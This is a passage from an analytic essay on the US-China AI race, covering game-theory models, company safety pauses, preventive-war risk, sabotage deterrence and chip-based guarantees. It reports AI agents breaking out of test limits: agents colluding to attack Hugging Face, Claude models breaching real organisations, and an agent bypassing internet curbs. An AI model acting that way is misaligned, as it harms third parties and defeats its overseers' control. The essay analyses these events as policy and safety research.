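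The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that when rivals are very hostile to each other and the state that is behind is still fairly capable, the shared risk falls as that state catches up. A simplified single round shows why. Suppose that a state will certainly lose if it waits, that losing does it 0.6 units of harm and that a disaster does it 1 unit. Using an immature system at once would give it a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The expected harm from this gamble is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.46, so it is better than waiting. If the state were much further behind and had only a 5% chance of winning, the expected harm would be 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.61, and waiting would be slightly better. The state would also wait if the rivals were less hostile and losing did it only 0.2 units of harm, because even the gamble with a 30% chance of winning would then have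 an expected harm of 0.22.

The leader may respond by taking more risks itself, to end the race before the other state causes a disaster. If the state in second place catches up, it has a better chance of winning with a version of AI it understands, so it can be more careful. A lead is safer than a tie when hostility is moderate or when the state in second place is too weak to win by taking risks.

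In 2026, China looked worryingly like the capable laggard, because its best models were only months behind. A slightly larger American lead might make China more desperate without making a gamble hopeless. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants might put China too far behind to gamble, but only if AI improved so quickly that a system one or two years old had little chance of success. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as a simple guide to whether other countries should widen or narrow such gaps. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model lower enmity never increases the risk when both states choose the safest equilibrium.

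They also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both hold back from using it. Cutting the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would stop holding back. A leader that used its extra months to make a system somewhat safer, and then deployed it sooner, could increase the overall risk in this way. The problem largely disappears when hostility is so high that the states would use their most powerful systems anyway.

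### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

A lead lets an AI developer be cautious without falling behind, but the developer still has to choose caution. Anthropic explicitly tied caution to having a lead in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

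This is Aschenbrenner's reasoning applied to a company. If Anthropic stopped while others were level with it, a less careful developer might take the lead. But under the new policy, Anthropic also no longer commits to pausing in a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues expect developers to be least cautious. And since Anthropic's competitors include other American companies, even a large American lead over China might not be enough for it to pause.

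Developers did pause several times that summer, without anything close to a two-year lead. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

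Anthropic had a similar problem when it set up cybersecurity tests incorrectly and its models attacked real targets, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

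OpenAI's next pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its developers had set.

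These decisions slowed the companies down, so pausing is sometimes possible despite competition. Later measurements don't indicate that the summer pauses allowed Chinese developers to catch up. But the companies were reacting to incidents that had already happened, and the summer pauses lasted weeks instead of the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind. It is also unclear whether the American lead influenced these decisions, since a company whose agents have just attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its position in the race.

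On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can discover a danger, but they do not slow development by themselves. The other two steps depend on competitors and on foreign governments, including China's. Amodei still wanted to stay ahead of China, and warned the same month of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. His position is consistent if the lead makes the slower pace possible, but he is asking Beijing to cooperate on safety with a company that also wants to restrict China's access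 to chips.

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). A few days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration, like other critics of regulation, cites the risk of losing ground to competitors. They doubt that the administration would use a lead for safety, since it has said it intends to pursue global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

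The president's position matters because American companies are competing with each other, and only the government could make all of them slow down at once. It declined to do so while the United States was ahead. A different president might decide otherwise, and so might the same one after a worse incident. Aschenbrenner's argument shows what a cautious government could do with a lead, but an estimate of the lead's value for safety has to allow for the chance that Washington would speed up development instead.

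### Could the race itself cause a loss of control?

The physicist Max Tegmark argues that the effort to keep a lead creates the danger it is supposed to reduce. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attacks Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly while keeping chips from its rivals. Tegmark thinks that if the West did this, China would almost certainly race too, and both sides would cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race" because both would lose if either built AGI that nobody could control. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone can control it, partly because the leading companies spend much less on control than on making their models more capable.

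Tegmark proposes that countries develop what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding new medicines. Developers of AGI would first have to give quantitative guarantees of safety. He compares this to the requirement that makers of jet engines show a failure rate below 0.0001% an hour. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, just as they regulate drugs and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

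Supporters of a lead reply that American restraint would not stop China. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei called the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct." Aschenbrenner has little hope for a negotiated slowdown, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. They therefore see a large lead as the only way to be careful without letting China get ahead. Tegmark can answer that China may not be racing towards superintelligence now, and that an American race could lead it to start.

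Whether a lead makes AI development safer depends largely on how long alignment would take. If developers needed an extra month to make superintelligence safe, the 2026 lead of eight months would be enough. If they needed an extra year, that lead would be too short, but a two-year lead would be enough. If they needed ten years, as someone as pessimistic as Tegmark might expect, neither lead would be enough, and only a general halt would help. Lengthening the lead from eight months to two years therefore improves safety only if the extra work takes between eight months and two years, and nobody knows whether it will.

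A commenter on Tegmark's essay notes that people also disagree about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. In the earlier example with invented values, an American attempt to dominate was worth 60, a balance 65 and Chinese dominance 20. Suppose that a loss of control is worth 0 and that a world in which both countries hold back is worth 65, the same as a balance. A 10% risk of losing control then lowers the value of the American attempt to 54. If the United States held back and China went ahead alone with the same risk, the outcome would be worth 18. Holding back is therefore the better choice for the United States only if the chance that China also holds back is above 77%.

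If the risk of losing control is 50%, the attempt is worth 30 and China going ahead alone is worth 10. Restraint is then better if the chance of Chinese restraint exceeds 36%. Two people with the same opinion of the CCP and the same doubts about its promises could therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about alignment.

The calculation favours racing in one respect, because it assumes that an American victory would bring dominance. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that AI could be powerful enough to destabilise civilisation without reliably giving the country that built it control over its rivals. If the United States raced in those circumstances, it would risk losing control of its AI and, even if it won, would still face a powerful and frightened China.

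## Does the pursuit of a lead raise the risk of war?

A frightened rival might attack before the race ends. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how states that do not want war can still come to fear each other. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other's response makes the first less safe too. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking was easier than defending and states could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

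Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers, but it clearly makes a country's intentions hard to judge. A model that helps a country find and repair flaws in its own software can also find flaws to exploit in a rival's. A data centre used to design medicines looks the same in satellite images as one used to design missiles. Americans who want a lead only for protection may believe that it threatens nobody, while Chinese officials may prepare for the worst and so confirm American fears.

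### When waiting is worse than fighting

War is so destructive that two governments could usually do better by agreeing on terms that reflected its likely result. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fail to agree is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Washington could sincerely offer Beijing generous terms today, but a later president with superintelligence could abandon them. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the danger comes mainly from large and rapid shifts in power, because when the shift is slow, the rising state can compensate its rival year by year.

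In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues from history that major wars typically start when a leading military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline and attacks while it can still win. One of his main examples is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, although historians still disagree about how much that fear contributed to the war. When there are only two great powers, Copeland thinks even the somewhat weaker one may attack. On his theory, China might start a war if it expected to fall hopelessly behind, and the United States might start one if it expected China to overtake it.

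A simple version of Powell's argument shows how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields the same benefit every year and is worth 1 in total. A benefit next year is worth d times as much as the same benefit now, so one year's benefit is worth 1 − d. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, at a cost c. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls by D.

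Fighting now is worth p − c. If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it at most all of this year's gains, 1 − d. From next year it can expect only what it could get by fighting then, p − D − c, and that is worth d(p − D − c) today. War therefore pays when

p − c > (1 − d) + d(p − D − c), or D > (1 − d)(1 − p + c)/d.

With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.08, so a state with an even chance of winning would fight if it expected its chance to fall below about 42% within a year. If its chance fell by 0.2 in one year, no offer could keep the peace, but if the same fall were spread over five years, at 0.04 a year, the rising state could make an acceptable offer each year. An intelligence explosion would therefore be dangerous even if it changed the balance of power no more than slow progress eventually would.

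| Chance of winning now (p) | Cost of war (c) | Discount factor (d) | Smallest yearly shift that makes war pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or more | 0.9 | War never pays |

Higher costs raise the threshold only slightly until they make war pointless. The prospect of nuclear retaliation may make c at least as large as p, in which case a state would do at least as well to give up the whole prize as to fight for it. War stops being worthwhile at a slightly lower cost, once p − c is no more than 1 − d, because the state could instead take one year's gains and then surrender.

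The condition assumes that both sides know the odds, that a war settles the dispute for good, and that each state cares only about its average outcome. It also assumes that an attack stops the decline. An attack that only delayed a rival's AI programme for a year would be worth much less. However, few governments would offer a rival everything they gained in a year, and smaller offers make war worthwhile sooner. The model also assumes that the rising state cannot slow its own rise. If it could, and its rival could see that it had, the problem would largely disappear.

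Sabotage is much less harmful than war to the country that starts it, so it may be worthwhile when war is not. Suppose that losing the whole prize counts as a loss of 1 for China, that an American breakthrough would leave China worse off by 0.2, and that sabotage had an even chance of preventing the breakthrough. Sabotage would then be worth 0.1 to China. If its only serious downside was a 2% chance of a nuclear war three times as bad as losing the whole prize, the expected loss would be 0.06, and China would go ahead. With a 4% chance, the expected loss would be 0.12, and it would not. A government could thus rationally risk a war that it would never choose to start. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also uses game theory to model the race as a series of strategic interactions between the two countries, as earlier strategists did for nuclear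 weapons.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this reasoning to AI. Supporters of a race to superintelligence assume that the first country to build it could defeat any other, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument. If these hold, China would have to see an American project as a threat to its existence and act before the Americans finished, because afterwards it could no longer deter them.

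Such an attack could be limited. China might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against American data centres and chip factories, in the hope that Washington would not respond with its full nuclear force. Katzke and Futerman think non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to escalate. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence, though, because the players don't face the consequences of a real war.

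American rhetoric has probably not reassured Beijing. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies would gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". Many Americans associate 1991 with the peaceful end of the Cold War, but for the Chinese Communist Party it is the year its Soviet counterpart lost power. Even a believable promise of American restraint would not remove every reason for an attack. Alongside the fear of American dominance, IAPS lists the fear that the United States would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a treaty about American intentions could not rule out such an accident.

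Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then, they argue, the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that needed huge data centres and a great deal of power would be hard to conceal. China might think it could still win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. Without strong computer security, China could steal American models and erase the lead, but preventing theft would give China more reason to use force.

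The argument is strongest against a sudden dash for superintelligence by one country. It is weaker against the competition as it stood in 2026, because Chinese leaders may not fully recognise the importance of superintelligence and may still hope to catch up. The United States might race because it expects them to recognise that importance later. And a country that is only months behind and has been good at copying may prefer to keep copying rather than attack. A lead of one to two years would allow more time for safety research, but it could take away China's hope of catching up. A longer lead may therefore raise the risk of war even if it helps make AI safer, especially if China expects the lead to keep growing.

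### Would leaders really attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash 2025), considers three scenarios for preventive war and judges its probability low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The analysis depends on how leaders expect power to shift, how well different kinds of attack would work, what losses they would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. According to the passages that Import AI quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they think these will come quickly and last.

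Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also convince them that they need to attack. Saying nothing is also risky, because leaders could discover AI's potential power in the middle of a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers without experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. A government that destroyed the wrong data centres because of poor intelligence would have started a war and gained nothing.

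History mostly supports this view. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets tested an atomic bomb in 1949, although some Americans proposed it. In the early 1960s, American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities and decided against it. Israel, however, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so such buildings are already military targets. But Iran did this during a war with the United States and was not trying to stop a breakthrough in AI.

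The Cuban missile crisis is the main reason for caution. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962, and President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might take such a risk again to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage. They think the temptation would be strongest if leaders had clear evidence that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Past complacency would then do little to prevent war.

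Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This reverses the usual picture, in which a desperate China attacks a peaceful American leader. A country that already had AGI would know that it worked, and might expect to win more easily and with smaller losses. In the table above, raising the chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.8 halves the shift needed to make war worthwhile. While only the United States had AGI, it would have to decide whether to let China catch up. It is reassuring that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years of nuclear monopoly, but it had few bombs then and could not be sure of destroying the Soviet programme.

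American analysts have begun to consider using force. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that officials rehearse when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Stokes has also written that if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres, while weighing the risk of a wider war. Planning for an attack does not mean intending one, but Chinese officials can read these proposals and may see them as a threat.

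### Taiwan and miscalculation

An AI race is more likely to worsen an existing dispute than to start a war by itself, and the dispute over Taiwan is the obvious candidate. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Export controls could add to the risk of war. As long as both countries depend on Taiwan's chip factories, both lose if a war destroys them. The more completely the United States cuts China off from the best chips, the less China has to lose and the more a blockade of Taiwan would hurt the United States alone. If the United States lost half its compute advantage, its lead in models would eventually shrink by roughly four to seven months, and China could cause that loss without attacking American soil.

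This argument has limits. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and an invasion across the strait would be extremely risky whatever it did to American chip supplies. Chinese industry still needs Taiwan's ordinary chips. New factories in Arizona will gradually reduce American dependence on the island, but until they can replace its output, Beijing might see a temporary opportunity, which is the situation that worries Copeland.

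War could also start because the two governments misjudge each other. A bargain can satisfy both sides only if each gets at least as much as it expects from war, after subtracting its losses. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by fighting. If both think they have a 65% chance of winning, each will accept 45% of the prize, and a bargain is still possible. If both put their chances at 75%, each will want at least 55%, and no division will satisfy them. AI makes such mutual optimism easier, because tests of the same models can give estimates of the lead that differ by many months. Rendall and colleagues add that one country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons.

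Faster warfare would leave less time to notice these mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that rapid decisions by AI could make hotlines between leaders useless. They also point out that a country may put its nuclear forces on higher alert if it believes AI lets its rival find and destroy them, even if that belief is wrong. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the Dead Hand, to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker power that was losing ground might be drawn to a similar system.

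Advanced AI might instead make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements, correct human misjudgements, and even allow countries to make binding commitments. Binding commitments would remove the cause of preventive war in Powell's theory, but AI might make them possible only after the most dangerous period. Contributors to Perry World House's volume disagree about whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous years before AGI or in the race itself. If the ambiguous years are riskier, getting through them quickly could be safer, provided the speed did not provoke an attack.

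### Is China racing?

Whether the United States can safely hold back depends on what China would do. Many supporters of a race assume the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is so dangerous that they face a trust dilemma instead, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country's payoff is 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

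Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could survive fairly imperfect verification. That conclusion depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than racing. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

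Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose less extreme payoffs. In one version of their argument, a country gets 3 if neither races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because racing is still better if there is any chance that the other side will race. Their case depends on their further claim that American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely. If China had a 20% chance of holding back while the United States raced, racing would have an expected payoff of 1.4. American restraint would be better only if it raised that chance above 47%.

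Such a large change is plausible if China is not already racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies behind much of the lobbying to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. They also doubt that Washington has consistently been racing, since it has repeatedly relaxed its export controls.

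The United States has raced before against a rival that was not really racing. It began the Manhattan Project partly because it feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. The American project continued after Germany's failure became clear, and the Soviet Union, which had been spying on the project, soon built its own bomb.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to three signs that there was no race to AGI: governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. Some of this evidence has since weakened. Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed, and in 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States. That September, Alibaba's chief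 executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's long-term goal was superintelligence. American agencies have also accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale.

This evidence shows that Chinese companies want to catch up, and that some want to build superintelligence. It is weaker evidence of what the government wants, because a company may close its models to make money, and a state may restrict travel to protect any valuable industry. The Chinese government's main AI plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy. The government has also refused some American chips, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which every month matters.

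CNAS considers four interpretations of China's conduct and sees a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never. This seems the best reading of the public evidence, although a secret government project would leave few public traces. It also means that American policy could still influence how hard China pursues AGI. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which neither leader would have much reason to do if he thought a race was already unavoidable.

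### The danger of falling behind

Supporters of a lead can accept much of this but reply that weakness also causes wars. If China overtook the United States in military use of AI, it might judge that it could take Taiwan quickly and that American forces could not stop it. The standard example is the 1930s, when British and French concessions encouraged Hitler to demand more. Frelinger and Mueller, who do not favour trying to win the race, still want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, because those forces could lead to aggression and escalation.

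The condition for preventive war applies whichever country is rising. If the United States held back alone while China raced ahead, American leaders would see their own chances fall, and Stokes's proposal shows that some of them might consider striking first. One-sided restraint could therefore cause the shift in power it was meant to avoid.

Jervis recognised that the right policy depends on what the rival wants. Firmness tends to provoke a state that mainly seeks security, while concessions tend to encourage one that seeks to expand. Suppose, with invented figures, that American racing adds three percentage points to the risk of war if China mainly wants security, and that American restraint adds six points if China wants to expand. Restraint would then be safer only if the chance that China wanted to expand was below one in three. People who read Chinese intentions differently can therefore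 draw opposite conclusions from the same theory. China's wish to control Taiwan makes its intentions harder to classify, because Beijing sees it as defending its own territory and Taiwan's supporters see it as expansion.

The United States could forgo a race to superintelligence without falling behind in everything else. Katzke and Futerman distinguish such a race from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage, which they say does not require one. Better missile defences for Taiwan, more secure software and a larger supply of ordinary drones could make an attack less attractive without threatening to end China's ability to defend itself. The distinction is harder to draw for chips and general-purpose models, because a country could use the same ones for defence or to build superintelligence.

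## How could a balance be kept stable as AI advances?

A balance is stable if no major state can gain by attacking or by secretly breaking away. Strong conventional defences would not be enough, because they might protect Taiwan but would not help Washington or Beijing detect whether the other was secretly building superintelligence. Stability would also require that each country's nuclear forces could survive a first strike, that neither country could jump from near-parity in AI to overwhelming superiority before the other could respond, and that each could see such a breakaway coming.

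The last two requirements are about time. A balance can survive an attempted breakaway if the rival can notice and respond before it succeeds. If a breakaway takes 12 months, and the rival notices after four and needs six to respond, it has two months to spare. If automated research cut the breakaway to five months, the rival would be too late even if it noticed on the first day. Secure nuclear forces give some protection, because a country that was too late could still deter an attack on its survival.

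The nuclear requirement applies to both sides, so an American who wants a stable balance should want Chinese missiles to be safe from American attack. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, suggested as early as 1962 that the balance of terror might become more stable once the Soviet Union also had forces sure to survive an attack.

The main proposals deal with different parts of the timing problem. Threats of sabotage would speed up the response to a breakaway, and special hardware would give earlier warning of one. A negotiated slowdown would make a breakaway take longer, and a convention prepared in advance could save months of talks.

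### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments already have a crude way to stop a rival from pulling decisively ahead in AI, by sabotaging the rival's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which an attack by either superpower would have destroyed both. If one country tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would have reason to fear both that it would succeed and that it would lose control of the AI. They could secretly interfere with its training runs and, if that failed, go as far as bombing its data centres.

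MAIM does not require a treaty. It limits only projects that threaten to upset the balance, and rivals would find these mostly by spying. Countries could still use AI in their economies and armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticise the proposal, accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

Whether the threat deters anyone depends on how likely it is to work. Let p be the chance that a rival notices a secret project in time, and s the chance that its sabotage then succeeds. A government that would gain G from a breakaway and lose L if a rival wrecked its project does better to hold back if

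(1 − ps)G < psL, or ps > G/(G + L).

If the loss is half the gain, the combined chance of noticing and successful sabotage (ps) has to be above two thirds to deter the government. An 80% chance of each gives only 64%, so the government would go ahead. If the loss were three times the gain, a 25% combined chance would be enough. But losses that large would probably require violent retaliation, so the threat is most effective when carrying it out is most likely to start a war.

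Critics have challenged *Superintelligence Strategy* on all three points: noticing, sabotage and escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Seeing enough is hard because data centres look alike from outside, whatever their use. False alarms are also likely. If a country attempted a breakaway in 2% of years, and its rival's spies caught 90% of attempts but also raised the alarm in 5% of years without an attempt, only about 27% of alarms would be real. A government that responded to every alarm with sabotage would usually hit a project that posed no special danger.

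Sabotage has a mixed record against nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied operations against Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy-water plant that supplied the German programme in February 1943, but it was running again within months, and the Allies had to bomb it and later sink a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost, and North Korea built its bomb. Sabotage delayed some of these programmes, and a similar delay in AI would help a country a few months behind if it used the time to catch up or negotiate. Sabotage would help much less if the leader could restart from a saved copy of its model.

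Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are most worried about escalation. AI may improve surveillance so much that nobody can sabotage a project secretly. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. The cybersecurity that protects American models from theft would also remove China's milder means of stopping a US breakaway.

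Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this. They treat physical attacks as a last resort and call MAIM only a "potentially stable" regime that needs care to maintain. They want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Remote data centres would mean fewer deaths in an attack, but this could also make an attack more tempting. Letting rivals see inside seems the most useful of these measures, because it would reduce false alarms and let a government prove it was not attempting a breakaway.

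### Guarantees built into chips

A country could offer such proof through its chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor, because frontier AI depends on it and governments can track the hardware or change its design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a design in which each AI chip would carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove certain facts about the chip's work, such as the size of a training run, while keeping the rest private. It could also block forbidden work.

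Chips that prove compliance but don't enforce it work only if someone will punish a country that breaks the rules or stops providing proof. Chips that enforced the rules themselves would keep doing so even if smugglers moved them to a secret data centre. Either system could fail if a country tampered with its chips or stockpiled large numbers of chips that lack the second processor. Aarne and Petrie therefore want inspectors in the factories, a register of chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies looking for violations.

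Neither country would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard, and a security chip could hide similar flaws. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the device jointly, or giving each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and having the chip lock if the processors' results differ. Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one doctored device if there were 1,000, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. These odds are good for detecting a large secret training project, but much worse for detecting a thief who needs to compromise only one device to copy a model.

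Countries could use such chips to support two kinds of promise. One kind, balance-of-power guarantees, would keep AI from significantly changing the distribution of power among the major states. Aarne and Petrie describe seven forms of these guarantees, only some of which need special chips.

| Form of guarantee | What countries would agree to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Caps on model size, data or computation | Algorithms keep improving, and a country with more chips can improve them faster |
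| Limits on data centres | A cap on total computing power in use | Countries must agree on each one's share |
| Limits on capability | A ceiling on what models can do in tests | Tests must work even when developers try to cheat |
| Sharing | Other states can use the leading models, perhaps for a fair price | Chips cannot easily enforce it without a trusted third party |
| Mutual veto | Each bloc can switch off much of the others' computing power | A narrower veto, over particular training runs, is hard to build |
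| Joint project | All frontier development happens in one international project | It asks a great deal of governments politically |
| Military limits | Forces stay at roughly their current size | AI might increase military power through software alone |

Aarne and Petrie compare the mutual veto to a less violent version of MAIM. They do not expect countries to use it regularly. A country that had fallen behind could threaten a veto, rather than a bombing, to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

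Sovereignty guarantees would let the distribution of power change, but would prevent any country from using AI to threaten another's independence. The country leading in AI could promise not to develop technology that would defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy other powerful new offensive weapons. To support the second promise, it might use the chips in its autonomous drones to prove that their software would refuse to attack. Aarne and Petrie consider this one of their most speculative ideas.

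A state that is ahead can accept a sovereignty guarantee more easily than a balance-of-power guarantee because it can keep most of its gains. Suppose the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and AI let the American economy grow by 10% a year and the Chinese economy by 5%. After 15 years, the American economy would be twice the size of China's. A balance-of-power guarantee would have to prevent this by slowing American growth or helping China keep up. A sovereignty guarantee would allow it as long as China could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. The United States would benefit too, because China would have less reason to attack American AI projects in self-defence.

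The two countries would also not have to agree on what balance was fair. The 1922 naval treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented their country's share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

For a country that is behind, a sovereignty guarantee is weaker than a balance-of-power guarantee. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences because they could undermine nuclear deterrents, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Future AI might also make it possible to defeat a deterrent in ways that treaty negotiators had not foreseen. Aarne and Petrie think monitoring for such inventions could eventually mean watching a country's entire research system. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the weaker country might be too far behind to insist on new limits. China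 would therefore have reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee while the gap was still small, even though the United States would find a sovereignty guarantee easier to offer.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

Monitoring can warn of a breakaway, but it does not slow one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would do both. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

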